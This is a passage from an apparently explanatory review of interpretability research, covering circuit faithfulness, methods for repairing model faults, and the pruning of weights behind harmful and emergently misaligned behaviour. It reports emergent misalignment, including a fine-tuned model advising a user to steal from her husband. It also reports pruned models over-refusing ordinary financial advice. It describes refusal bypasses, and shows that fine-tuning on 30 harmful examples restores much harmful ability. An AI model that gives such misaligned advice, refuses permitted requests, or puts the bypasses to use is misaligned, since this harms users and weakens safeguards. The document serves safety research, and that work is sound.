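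Sparse attention can be misleading as an explanation. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) studied text classifiers whose attention gave exactly zero weight to many positions. The words at the remaining positions may not be the only ones that determined the answer, because attention usually works on internal representations, which already mix information from several words. In "not good", for example, the representation at "good" may already include the "not", so a model that attends only to "good" can still depend on both words.

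Across three classification tasks, they could not use sparse attention to identify a small set of influential words. In their main example, increasing the sparsity weakened the correlation between attention and the measured importance of each word. They suggest that sparse attention may change how the model spreads information among its internal representations. They also cite Treviso and Martins, who found that sparse attention helped on a different measure of explanation. Draye and colleagues' sparse attention edges have the same limitation, since they show where information moved but not which words it originally came from.

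An earlier attempt to build readable neurons, using an activation function called SoLU, had a related problem. SoLU boosts the strongest activations in a layer and suppresses the rest, and more neurons then seemed to have a single meaning. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, however, the model could still pass suppressed information through layer normalisation, which rescales the activations afterwards, so some of the superposition had moved rather than disappeared. Weight-sparse training sets weights to exactly zero, so rescaling can't restore a missing connection, but the model may still combine concepts in other ways. Gao and colleagues say that some concepts in their circuits remain spread over several nodes, which also do other things.

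### Whether people understand the whole model

Gao and colleagues interpreted their own circuits and acknowledge that compact circuits don't fully capture what people mean by interpretability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a language model to do the interpreting. Neither team tested whether people who had not built the models could predict a weight-sparse model's behaviour better than a dense model's.

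*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes a strict standard called simulatability, which a model meets if a person can consider all of it at once and work through its calculations in a reasonable time. Even simple kinds of model fail if they are large enough, so a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Weight-sparse language models are also far too large to pass, since no one can keep even a million nonzero weights in mind. A person can at best simulate one circuit at a time.

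In the closest experiment on a neural network, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) made only the last layer of ResNet-50 sparse (*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*). That layer normally combines 2,048 features to choose a label. The sparse version used about 20 to 30 features for each label and lowered accuracy on standard images from 74.0% to 72.2%.

They then showed people pictures of five features that the layer used for a label, along with the features' weights but not the label itself, and asked them to guess which of three images the model would score highest for that label. People were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one. Random guessing would give 33%.

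This is good evidence that sparsity can help people predict a model's output. Part of the benefit probably comes from selecting only five features, which are a large share of the sparse layer's 25 but a tiny share of the dense layer's 2,048. That is also a real advantage of sparse layers, because a short explanation leaves out much less. When Wong and colleagues kept only the 10 most heavily weighted features for each label, the sparse version's accuracy was 69.8% and the dense version's was 58.5%. Without those 10 features, the sparse version's accuracy fell to 10.8%, while the dense version's was still 55.2%. All the earlier layers were still dense, however, so people could see which features the model combined but not how it computed them.

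Being able to predict what a model will do doesn't necessarily help people notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see its formula or only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any differences between groups came from how the model was presented.

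People who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting the model's output, but they were no better at following the model when it was right. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model when it greatly overestimated the price of an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment. In another experiment, people made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the last experiment, a note pointing out the unusual features almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Someone monitoring a language model through a readable circuit could be distracted in the same way, so a useful monitoring tool may need to point out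 unusual cases as well as show how the circuit works.

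## Using a circuit to find and repair a fault

To repair a fault in a neural network, a researcher has to reproduce it, find the part that causes it, change that part, and check that everything else still works. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict two kinds of wrong answer, but they don't report trying to fix either one. The best-documented repairs were made in dense models, and some didn't use circuits.

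### Circuits that don't make the model's mistakes

A circuit can explain a model's mistake only if it makes the same mistake. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits do this by measuring how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model when the model is right and, separately, how often it gives the same wrong answer when the model is wrong.

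They used indirect object identification in GPT-2, school science questions and subtraction in models with up to 8 billion weights, and a task about Python documentation in a small attention-only model. All of these models are dense. On the names task, GPT-2 chose the wrong name for 884 of 100,000 prompts. With mean ablation, the circuits gave these results:

| Circuit | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
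|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so when a circuit doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors, it gives the right answer. The circuit found by hand is therefore slightly more accurate than the model, at about 99.4% compared with 99.1%. EAP-IG reproduces the model's errors best, but its circuit has 6,498 edges, compared with 402 in ACDC's.

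Pruning for right answers tends to produce circuits that leave out the part of the model that causes a fault. Suppose that some heads always put the right name's score 3 points above the wrong name's, and that another head adds 4 points to the wrong name's score on one prompt in 100. The model gets that prompt wrong. Pruning favors removing the other head because this corrects the mistake, which lowers the task loss, and also makes the circuit smaller.

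This can't be the whole explanation, because the three automatic searches in the table were designed to match the full model's predictions, right or wrong. Errors made up only about 1% of the search prompts, so failing to reproduce them hardly affected the average. In a separate test of ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight. The circuits then reproduced 37.0% of errors instead of 9.3%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

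The gap also appears where errors are common. Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, gets 38% of the harder science questions in the search data wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Some of this gap may come from close answers, which a small change to the scores would flip. For Llama 3.1 on the same questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 54.9% of the errors but only 46.7% of equally close right answers. Closeness explains little on the names task, where the circuit found by hand reproduced 94.9% of equally close right answers and 14.8% of the errors.

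To find out what that circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add to it, this time optimizing the circuit to reproduce the model's mistakes. They made 63 additions, each consisting of one head at one position in the prompt. On new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and simply shifting the scores towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%.

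In one of these errors, GPT-2 completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The object often affected the answer, though it should make no difference. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with the corresponding signal for "snack", the circuit chose the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Much of the effect passed through the S-inhibition heads, which normally stop the model from copying the repeated name.

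These errors occur because heads required for the task receive a misleading signal. A repair would have to change that signal, since there is no separate faulty circuit to delete. The analysis covers only one circuit on one task, so other faults may be easier to separate.

### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

Some faults stay in a circuit because they help on the examples the researcher has. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) deliberately created such a fault by training a classifier, based on the dense model Pythia-70m, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every example right by detecting gender.

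Their method, SHIFT, lets a person remove such a shortcut without collecting new labels:

1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's right answers. Its nodes are the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the model.
2. Interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it and the words it makes more or less likely.
3. Set the features that have nothing to do with the task to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data.

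The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women from each profession. The gender column below shows how often its answer matched the person's gender, so about 50% means it no longer relied on gender. The last column gives its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

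| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing, the main alternative that also works without new labels, classifies a text by its similarity to a list of named concepts. It performed worse than SHIFT. The researchers also tried removing 55 neurons, which they chose using gender labels because they could not interpret the neurons, but the result was still much worse than SHIFT's. Choosing 55 features with the same labels gave the same accuracy on profession as choosing features by human judgement.

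This is good evidence that reading a circuit can help people repair a model, especially since SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. But gender is an easy shortcut to recognise, and the repaired classifier performed only one task. It would be much harder to decide which features of a general-purpose model are irrelevant to answering honestly.

### Searching on the errors themselves

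A researcher who has examples of a fault can search for it directly. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) searched for parts whose removal corrects a model's errors, whereas pruning usually looks for the parts that a behaviour needs. The search masked rows of the MLP matrices in two dense models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1. Each row computes a single number.

RESCUE starts with problems that the model got wrong. Another language model corrects each answer with as few changes as possible. RESCUE then learns a mask that makes the corrected answers more likely while preserving answers that were already right.

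A mask that works on these fixed texts may fail when the model writes its own answer, because an early mistake changes everything that follows. RESCUE therefore has the masked model write four answers to each problem and adjusts the mask to favour the better ones. It then restores any rows it didn't need to remove, and retrains only the rows still in the mask. Because it scores whole answers, RESCUE doesn't need the single decisive token that most pruning methods depend on.

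For each model, Liu and colleagues built five sets of 100 maths problems that trigger similar errors. On Qwen's sets, switching off 0.26–0.44% of the rows raised accuracy from 0–4% to 76–94%. As a control, they ran the mask search from random starting masks of the same size on two sets per model. None of the resulting circuits gave more than 30% accuracy, while RESCUE's gave 90–95%, so it matters which rows the search selects.

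However, the sets included problems that RESCUE had used to find the rows, and the circuit helped less on some reworded problems. On problems about averages after dropping the lowest score, the same circuit raised Qwen's accuracy from 4% to 94% with the original wording, but only from 3% to 16% with new wording. Across all five types of problem, the average gain on reworded versions was 15 percentage points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. Much of what RESCUE found in Qwen therefore seems to depend on the wording.

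Liu and colleagues also repaired a mixed set of errors and tested the retrained models on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. They compared RESCUE with ordinary fine-tuning using a low-rank adapter (LoRA) and with a mask learned only from the corrected answers. To check for side effects, they averaged the models' scores on eight other tests.

| Repair | Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, other tests |
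|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 73% | 62.4% |
| LoRA | 88% | 50% | 56.6% |
| Corrected answers only | 87% | 73% | 60.0% |
| RESCUE | 91% | 77% | 61.2% |

RESCUE did best on both models and had fewer side effects. The comparison with LoRA is less convincing for Llama, because the fine-tuning itself seems to have gone badly, with a fall from 73% to 50%. LoRA worked on Qwen, and RESCUE beat it there by 3 percentage points.

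The results on medical questions show why a repair needs testing on new examples. RESCUE mostly fixed the particular questions in the repair set. It raised Llama's accuracy on that set from 0% to 81%, but Llama's score on the broader medical benchmark stayed at 59%. Qwen's benchmark score rose from 59% to 60%, the same as with LoRA.

### Strengthening parts that already work

Another kind of repair leaves the faulty parts in place and strengthens reliable ones. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven dense models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, close parentheses. Each prompt needed one to four closing parentheses. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, failed every prompt that needed three or four.

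Many attention heads and neurons directly promote one answer or another, and most are reliable only in a narrow range of cases, though a few heads do much better. In CodeLlama, a single head in layer 30 promoted the right answer almost every time, while the full model was right 96% of the time. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models fail because unreliable parts outweigh the reliable ones.

The researchers ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the hard prompts from 0% to about 100%. When they strengthened 20 heads in each of three larger models, scores on a general programming test changed from 30.5% to 29.9% for CodeLlama, from 11.6% to 17.1% for Llama 2, and from 10.4% to 11.0% for Pythia. They could not check whether the repair harmed the GPT-2 models' general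 programming ability, because those models already scored zero on the test. The bracket prompts were synthetic and very similar to one another, which probably made the repair look more effective than it would be on ordinary code.

Rai and colleagues also tried strengthening the heads that a circuit search ranked highest. This worked about as well in the models with over a billion weights, but failed in the smaller ones. A circuit includes heads that pass information to later heads, and strengthening their signals can disrupt those later heads. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five such heads to an otherwise successful repair cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%. Knowing that a head matters to a behaviour is therefore not enough to know how to change it.

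A successful repair doesn't prove that the researcher has found the cause of a fault. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four attention heads raised accuracy to about 100%.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports a more dramatic repair, but its evidence is weak. With some prompt formats, Llama 3.1 answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. The paper reports that copying attention patterns from a working format into any eight even-numbered heads of one layer fixes this every time. But the 1,000 trials repeat the same prompt with no randomness in the model's answers, so they provide little more evidence than a single trial. Only two of the five pairs of numbers tested showed the fault, and the repair worked on just one of them. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the question-and-answer format fails or works.

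### Faults with a known cause

Nobody has a reference answer for a fault that arose in training, so in *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) planted known faults, two or three in each of 42 pretrained networks with up to 230 million weights. They gave AI agents 25 minutes to repair each network by editing its weights directly. The agents could run the network 50 times but could not train it, and they received no circuits.

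The score is the share of lost performance that the repair restores. If a fault cuts accuracy from 71% to 12% and a repair raises it to 49%, the repair has restored 37 of the 59 lost points, for a score of 63%. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 80%, and most others scored between 10% and 38%.

The agents found the faults more easily than they fixed them. Of the 19 agents, 13 edited or named a damaged part in at least two thirds of their attempts, but only GPT-6.2 Astra solved more than 35% of the problems. The other agents often made a correct edit and then undid it. In 85% of these cases, the edit had not improved performance, because the faults masked one another and fixing one alone restored less than 20% of the lost performance.

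Understanding how the network works could help repair a fault, since it would give a reason to keep an edit before the score improves. In one example, GPT-6.2 Astra kept its first correct edit because the repaired layers looked like healthy ones, while Claude Fable 5.2 dropped the same edit because the score hadn't changed.

A test can also stop a bad repair early. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights repairing a damaged copy of itself. The model first edited the earliest layers, which did not help. It then measured the output matrices, found one in layer 30 with unusually large values, and limited the most extreme weights there and in several early layers. The edited copy solved problems that the damaged one could not. A further change made the results worse, so the model dropped it.

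Planted faults are more convenient than natural ones because restoring the original weights is certain to repair them. A model that learned to deceive during training may never have had an honest version to restore.

### Tracing misaligned answers to features

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI looked for the causes of misaligned answers from a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. For some prompts, the model's answers were acceptable on some attempts and misaligned on others, so they collected 35 pairs, each with an acceptable and a misaligned answer to the same prompt.

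Their method estimates how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributed to an answer. If *a* is the model's activations at one token of the prompt, *d* is the feature's direction and *g* is the gradient of the loss on the answer, the estimate is

attribution = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − average of *a*) · *d*)

This approximates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature returned to its average level. Edge attribution patching uses essentially the same shortcut. Suppose the feature is 2 above its average. If the gradient along its direction is −0.2 for the misaligned answer, its attribution for that answer is 0.4. If the gradient is 0.1 for the acceptable answer, its attribution is −0.2, and the difference is 0.6.

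The researchers averaged these differences over all the pairs and selected the 100 features with the highest averages. Taking the difference helps with long answers because the features needed to write fluent English should contribute similarly to both and largely cancel out.

The researchers then tested each feature by steering, which means pushing the model's activations along the feature's direction while it writes. GPT-5 graded the new answers. Many of the 100 features reduced misalignment when suppressed, or caused it when added to a separate, aligned model. They compared these features with 100 chosen by a simpler method they had used before, which picks the features whose activity differs most between the two models. The attribution method found more features that affected misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

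A second experiment, with 148 pairs of answers, examined a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature ranked first in both experiments. It is most active on emotionally charged political writing, and the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. Steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, so one feature can influence different kinds of bad answer. But because ordinary political writing also activates it, suppressing it might harm the model's other outputs.

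Dupre la Tour and Mossing found individual features rather than a full circuit, and they did not use a weight-sparse model. Their results are good evidence about causes, but steering is not a repair, because it leaves the weights unchanged and someone has to apply it every time the model runs. They also give no figures for its effect on other abilities.

A lasting repair may also have to restore something that fine-tuning weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features linked to a helpful assistant became less active after training on bad advice, and steering experiments showed that these features help keep the model aligned. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples is a simpler alternative to feature-based repair. It can restore an emergently misaligned model's alignment without anyone having to identify the responsible features.

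## Pruning the weights behind harmful and misaligned behaviour

Pruning, unlike steering, changes the model itself. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pruned ordinary dense models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights to test whether harmful answers depend on a small set of weights that have little effect on anything else the models do. They did not trace a circuit or work out what any single weight does, because removing a behaviour requires neither.

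### Scoring weights on harmful and harmless text

The B-TAP method uses two sets of examples. One contains 412 harmful requests with answers that comply. A copy of the model with its refusals disabled wrote these answers, so they resemble what the model itself would produce. The other set contains 412 ordinary instructions with harmless answers.

The program gives each weight *w* a score, averaged over the harmful answers:

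score = *w* · ∂loss/∂*w*

Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*w*, so the loss changes by roughly minus the score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Zeroing it should raise the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.1, which means the weight was making that answer more likely. If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and zeroing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely.

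B-TAP keeps the sign of the score and prunes only weights with strongly negative scores. A method that used only the size of the score would treat these two weights alike. Like edge attribution patching, and unlike mask learning, B-TAP computes its scores only once, so it too can miss weights that matter only in combination.

Many weights that help a model write harmful answers also help it write anything else. The program therefore scores every weight again on the ordinary instructions, ignoring the sign this time, and exempts those with the largest scores:

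pruned weights = (most negative scores on harmful answers) − (largest scores on harmless answers)

B-TAP would keep the weight of 0.5 if it also had one of the largest scores on ordinary instructions. This exemption serves much the same purpose as the contrasting prompts in a circuit search, and it lets B-TAP work on long answers that have no single decisive token.

The researchers tried different cut-offs for the two lists, looking for settings that kept harmfulness low on 100 further requests and reduced accuracy on trivia questions as little as possible. The final sets contain about 0.0005% of a model's weights, or about 70,000 in a model with 14 billion.

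### How much harmful behaviour goes away

The three main models were Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, and two versions of Qwen 2.5, with 14 and 32 billion. All three normally refuse harmful requests, so a pruned model might seem safer just because it refused more often. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested the models with techniques that get past refusals, the strongest of which also disables refusal inside the model. An automatic classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1, with high scores only for answers that complied with the request and gave specific, relevant information.

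With the strongest bypass, the unpruned models scored between 0.64 and 0.79 on requests similar to those used for pruning. Pruning that lowered trivia accuracy by at most 5 percentage points reduced the harmfulness of answers by 82% for Llama, 95% for the smaller Qwen and 91% for the larger Qwen. When pushed to comply, pruned models often produced repetitive text or vague warnings.

Pruning worked less well on requests from a different collection. With the same bypass, the pruned Llama scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 before pruning. The smaller pruned Qwen scored 0.13 and the larger one 0.46. The pruning settings may also have differed between the two tests, so the new requests may not explain the whole gap. Even so, at 0.46 the larger Qwen could still give a good deal of harmful help.

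Pruning had mixed results against five other kinds of bypass, reducing scores by 32% to more than 99%. The smallest reduction, from 0.224 to 0.153, was for the larger Qwen after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, which weakened the safeguards of all three models. Llama also remained vulnerable to very long prompts, even after pruning cut its score from 0.425 to 0.239.

Two controls support the choice of weights. Pruning an equal number of random weights of similar size changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Pruning the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness, but less than pruning the top-ranked ones did.

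### One mechanism for different kinds of harm

To test whether different kinds of harm share weights, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights using requests from one category and measured the effect on requests from another. They first removed requests that belonged to both categories. For instance, a request for malware that steals personal data would count as both malware and a privacy violation.

Pruning the weights selected for any one category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. For example, pruning the weights selected for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weights selected for different harm categories overlapped more with one another than with those selected for answering trivia questions.

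This is good evidence that the categories share something, but it may not be a concept of harm. Every harmful example is also a compliant answer to a request that the model has learned to refuse. The shared weights might help the model comply with requests it has learned to refuse, whatever the reason for refusing.

The side effects of pruning fit this reading. The unpruned Llama refused 2.3% of requests for ordinary financial advice, a subject close to some forbidden requests, while the pruned one refused 70.1%. The pruned Qwen models refused no more than 1.4% of these requests, but the smaller one apologised in 73% of its responses and the larger one in 46%, usually before answering. Standard tests of general ability would not detect this kind of damage.

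### Recognising harm without producing it

A model that can't write malware might still need to recognise it, for instance to moderate content. Orgad and colleagues measured both abilities before and after pruning the weights behind harmful answers:

| Measure | Llama 8B, before | After | Qwen 14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
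| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests recognised | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

Pruning almost eliminated harmful answers here and did much less damage to the other abilities. But the models got worse at recognising harmless requests. Llama misjudged about a third of them, up from 2% before pruning, which would be a serious problem in a content filter.

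These figures also depend on a mild bypass of refusals, because the pruned models tended to refuse anything that mentioned harm. Without the bypass, the smaller Qwen refused 99% of the time when asked to explain why a request was harmful, up from 1%. The model could still explain, but a user would rarely have seen it do so.

Refusal seems to use different weights from harmful generation, since removing either set left the other behaviour intact. Pruning the refusal weights in only five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as pruning them throughout the model. For harmful generation, no block of layers covering a quarter of the model was enough, and in the Qwen models not even half was. The weights behind harmful generation are therefore few but scattered, so a monitor that read only one or two layers might miss much of what they do.

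The separation from explanation is less complete. After one method of removing refusals, the smaller Qwen still wrote fluent explanations of harm, but some were nonsense. For example, it wrote that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

### Skills that don't separate

If any ability could be pruned as cleanly as harmful generation, the result would reveal little about harm. Orgad and colleagues therefore used the same method with 1,000 trivia questions to look for weights behind factual knowledge. Harmful generation declined roughly in step with factual accuracy, and no setting reduced one without the other.

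That control is useful but lopsided. A model that loses facts should get worse at giving detailed harmful instructions, which rely on facts, but a model that loses the ability to give harmful instructions need not get worse at trivia. A fairer comparison would be with another specialised kind of writing, such as legal contracts or poetry. The researchers acknowledge that other abilities might separate cleanly too.

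Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a case where skills are tangled together even though the task allows them to be separate. They trained small networks on inputs with six switches and 18 other bits, split into six groups of three, one group per switch. If one switch is on, the network has to output whether its group contains an odd or even number of ones. If three switches are on, the network has to do this for the nine bits in their groups combined. For example, the groups 101, 100 and 111 contain six ones in total, so the answer is "even".

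The training data combined groups 1 to 3 with each other and groups 4 to 6 with each other, but never mixed the two sets. A network could therefore have used separate neurons for the two skills. The researchers removed the neurons that mattered least to the first skill, then retrained the network briefly. Even when they removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the first skill recoverable, some of the second was often recoverable too. Results varied with the random starting weights, and the skills did separate in some networks.

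Skills may share parts because complicated ones build on simpler ones. In a related experiment, the researchers trained networks to combine four groups of four bits. The combination was learned by 27 of 40 networks when training also included each group on its own, but by none when training included only the combination. Removing a simple skill could therefore damage every skill built on it, which may be why factual knowledge was so hard to isolate in the larger models.

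Michaud and colleagues could make the skills separate with more training. They continued to train the network on the skill they wanted to keep and charged it for every neuron it used:

penalty = *λ* · (sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights))

A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds a penalty of 5*λ*. Halving both weights halves the penalty, so it keeps pushing them down just as strongly as they get smaller, and the weights of neurons that contribute little fall towards zero. After this training, the researchers could prune the network more heavily, and they could not recover the second skill at any level of pruning. As with weight-sparse training, the training objective created the structure that made pruning work.

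They also tried to reduce Llama 3.2, a language model with 1 billion weights, to a specialist in Python code. After some retraining, removing the parts that scored lowest on Python worked no better than removing parts at random, so the scores were not a way to locate separate Python neurons in this model, if it had any.

In the experiments on harmful generation, by contrast, random pruning had almost no effect and targeted pruning had a large one. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

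- Michaud and colleagues removed whole neurons and residual channels, while B-TAP removes single weights. A neuron that takes part in several skills can lose one weight and keep the rest.
- They wanted to keep one broad skill and discard everything else. Python draws on much of what a language model knows, whereas removing harmful generation can leave almost all of the model alone.
- They retrained after pruning, which can repair a poor choice of parts. Retraining also brings harmful answers back.
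- Their language model was small. Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful generation from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights either. In one with 7 billion they could, but at a significant cost.

Michaud and colleagues used a simple search and say a better one might achieve more. They also did not check how much ability their Python-specialised model had lost in other subjects.

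### Separability grows during alignment training

Developers usually train a model first on general text and then on examples of good behaviour (alignment training). Orgad and colleagues examined several training stages of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using checkpoints its developers had released. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness when trivia accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points. The researchers used the strongest bypass only on the last three stages.

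| Stage of training | Weaker bypass | Strongest bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37% | – |
| Further pretraining | 46% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70% | – |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Learning from preferences | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

Harmful generation became easier to remove at each stage under the weaker bypass. The two columns differ most after fine-tuning on example answers, when pruning seems mainly to strengthen refusals and much of its effect therefore disappears once the researchers disable refusal. Pruning affects harmful generation itself more strongly after the next stage, in which the model learns to prefer good answers to bad ones. The small drop after reinforcement learning may not mean much, since the two final stages give similar results (94% and 96%) when trivia accuracy is allowed to fall by 10 points.

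Results from other models only partly support this. Under the weaker bypass, the reduction for Llama was 47.5% before alignment training and 92.2% after it. For the larger Qwen, it was 93.4% before and 94.0% after. Qwen's initial training data may have included examples of refusals, since the model refused 40% of harmful requests before alignment training, even with the bypass. For Mistral, which has 7 billion weights and no explicit safety training, the reduction was only 12% under the strongest bypass.

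Alignment training is therefore a likely but unproven cause of the separation. The stages of OLMo differ in their data as well as their training method, and there is only one such series. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment would be needed to determine which step matters.

If this is right, alignment training teaches a model when to refuse and also gathers the weights that harmful answers depend on into a set that researchers can remove. Circuits for misbehaviour might then be easier to find after alignment training than before it. The finding may not extend to misbehaviour that alignment training never targeted.

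### Pruning before a model becomes misaligned

Emergent misalignment is a harder case, because the model misbehaves in response to harmless questions. Orgad and colleagues asked whether pruning a model before fine-tuning it on bad data could keep it from becoming broadly misaligned.

They used three datasets from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*: bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, and risky financial advice. Each experiment had four steps:

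1. Score the weights on 1,000 examples of one kind of bad advice.
2. Prune the weights with the most negative scores, except those needed for ordinary tasks.
3. Fine-tune the pruned model on 5,000 other examples, either of the same kind of bad advice or of another.
4. Ask the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and have GPT-4o judge the answers.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data.

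Pruning reduced emergent misalignment for all three models and all three subjects. In one example, a user says she has had enough of her husband and asks what to do. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the smaller Qwen suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the version pruned before fine-tuning suggested a break or couples therapy.

The effect often carried over between subjects. For example, pruning weights found with medical advice could also reduce the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on financial advice. These cross-subject results are stronger evidence than the within-subject ones, because the researchers chose the pruning settings that gave the least emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on the same subject. That choice could make the within-subject results look better than they would in a fresh test.

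Pruning random weights did not reduce emergent misalignment, and pruning the weights behind harmful answers to harmful requests reduced it only occasionally, and by much less. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to depend largely on different weights from compliance with harmful requests. Removing one may leave the other in place, and a monitor built for one might well miss the other.

The pruned models still learned the bad advice itself. Another language model rated how strongly the answers showed the behaviour in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 10. Models scored close to zero before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the pruned and unpruned models had almost the same high scores, even on the 1,000 examples used for pruning. Pruning mainly limited how far the behaviour spread, so a model pruned before training on bad medical advice would still give dangerous answers to medical questions.

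Pruning mostly preserved general ability, with some exceptions. For example, the smaller Qwen became significantly worse at coding after pruning with the extreme sports data. The experiments did not include insecure code, the original cause of emergent misalignment, because it has this effect only in the specialised coding versions of these model families.

### Why the misalignment spreads

Other work on emergent misalignment also points to a compact, shared basis. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion weights. The effect also appeared after fine-tuning with a single rank-1 adapter, which can change a layer's output along only one direction.

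*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a direction in a model's activations. Adding it makes a normal model misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model realigns that model. A direction taken from one fine-tuned model also works on models fine-tuned on other datasets. Some adapters specialised in the narrow subject of the training data, while others produced general misalignment. This fits the pruning result, in which the spread of misalignment could be separated from the bad advice.

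*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) offers a reason why training on a narrow subject spreads misalignment. A model can learn to misbehave only in that subject, but misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution. Perhaps pruning removes weights that make the general solution easy to reach, leaving the narrow one as the better option. Nobody has tested this directly, but one could compare the efficiency of the two solutions before and after pruning.

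### What pruning leaves behind

The pruned weights are not a complete circuit. They are necessary for most harmful answers but would clearly not be sufficient, since a model also needs knowledge and command of language to write one. Pruning them is an easy way to disrupt the behaviour, but it doesn't explain the computation around them.

Retraining shows that much of that computation survives. Michaud and colleagues briefly retrained their small networks to check whether a skill had really gone. The retraining was too short to teach the skill from nothing, so if the skill came back, part of it must have remained after pruning. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on just 30 harmful examples, and the models largely regained the ability to produce harmful answers. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model the facts it needs for five kinds of harmful request, so the pruned models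 must still have had that knowledge.

The recovery was incomplete. When a language model rated the new answers' usefulness to a malicious user, the unpruned models had a median score of 9 out of 10, and the pruned models had many more low scores. When asked to develop a tool for generating fake reviews, the unpruned Llama gave a full specification, while the pruned one gave only a one-sentence description. The automatic classifier gave these two answers similar scores, 0.95 and 0.81.

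Anyone who can fine-tune a pruned model can therefore undo much of the pruning, which matters most for models whose weights are public. Orgad and colleagues present B-TAP as a way to study models, not as a safeguard ready for use.

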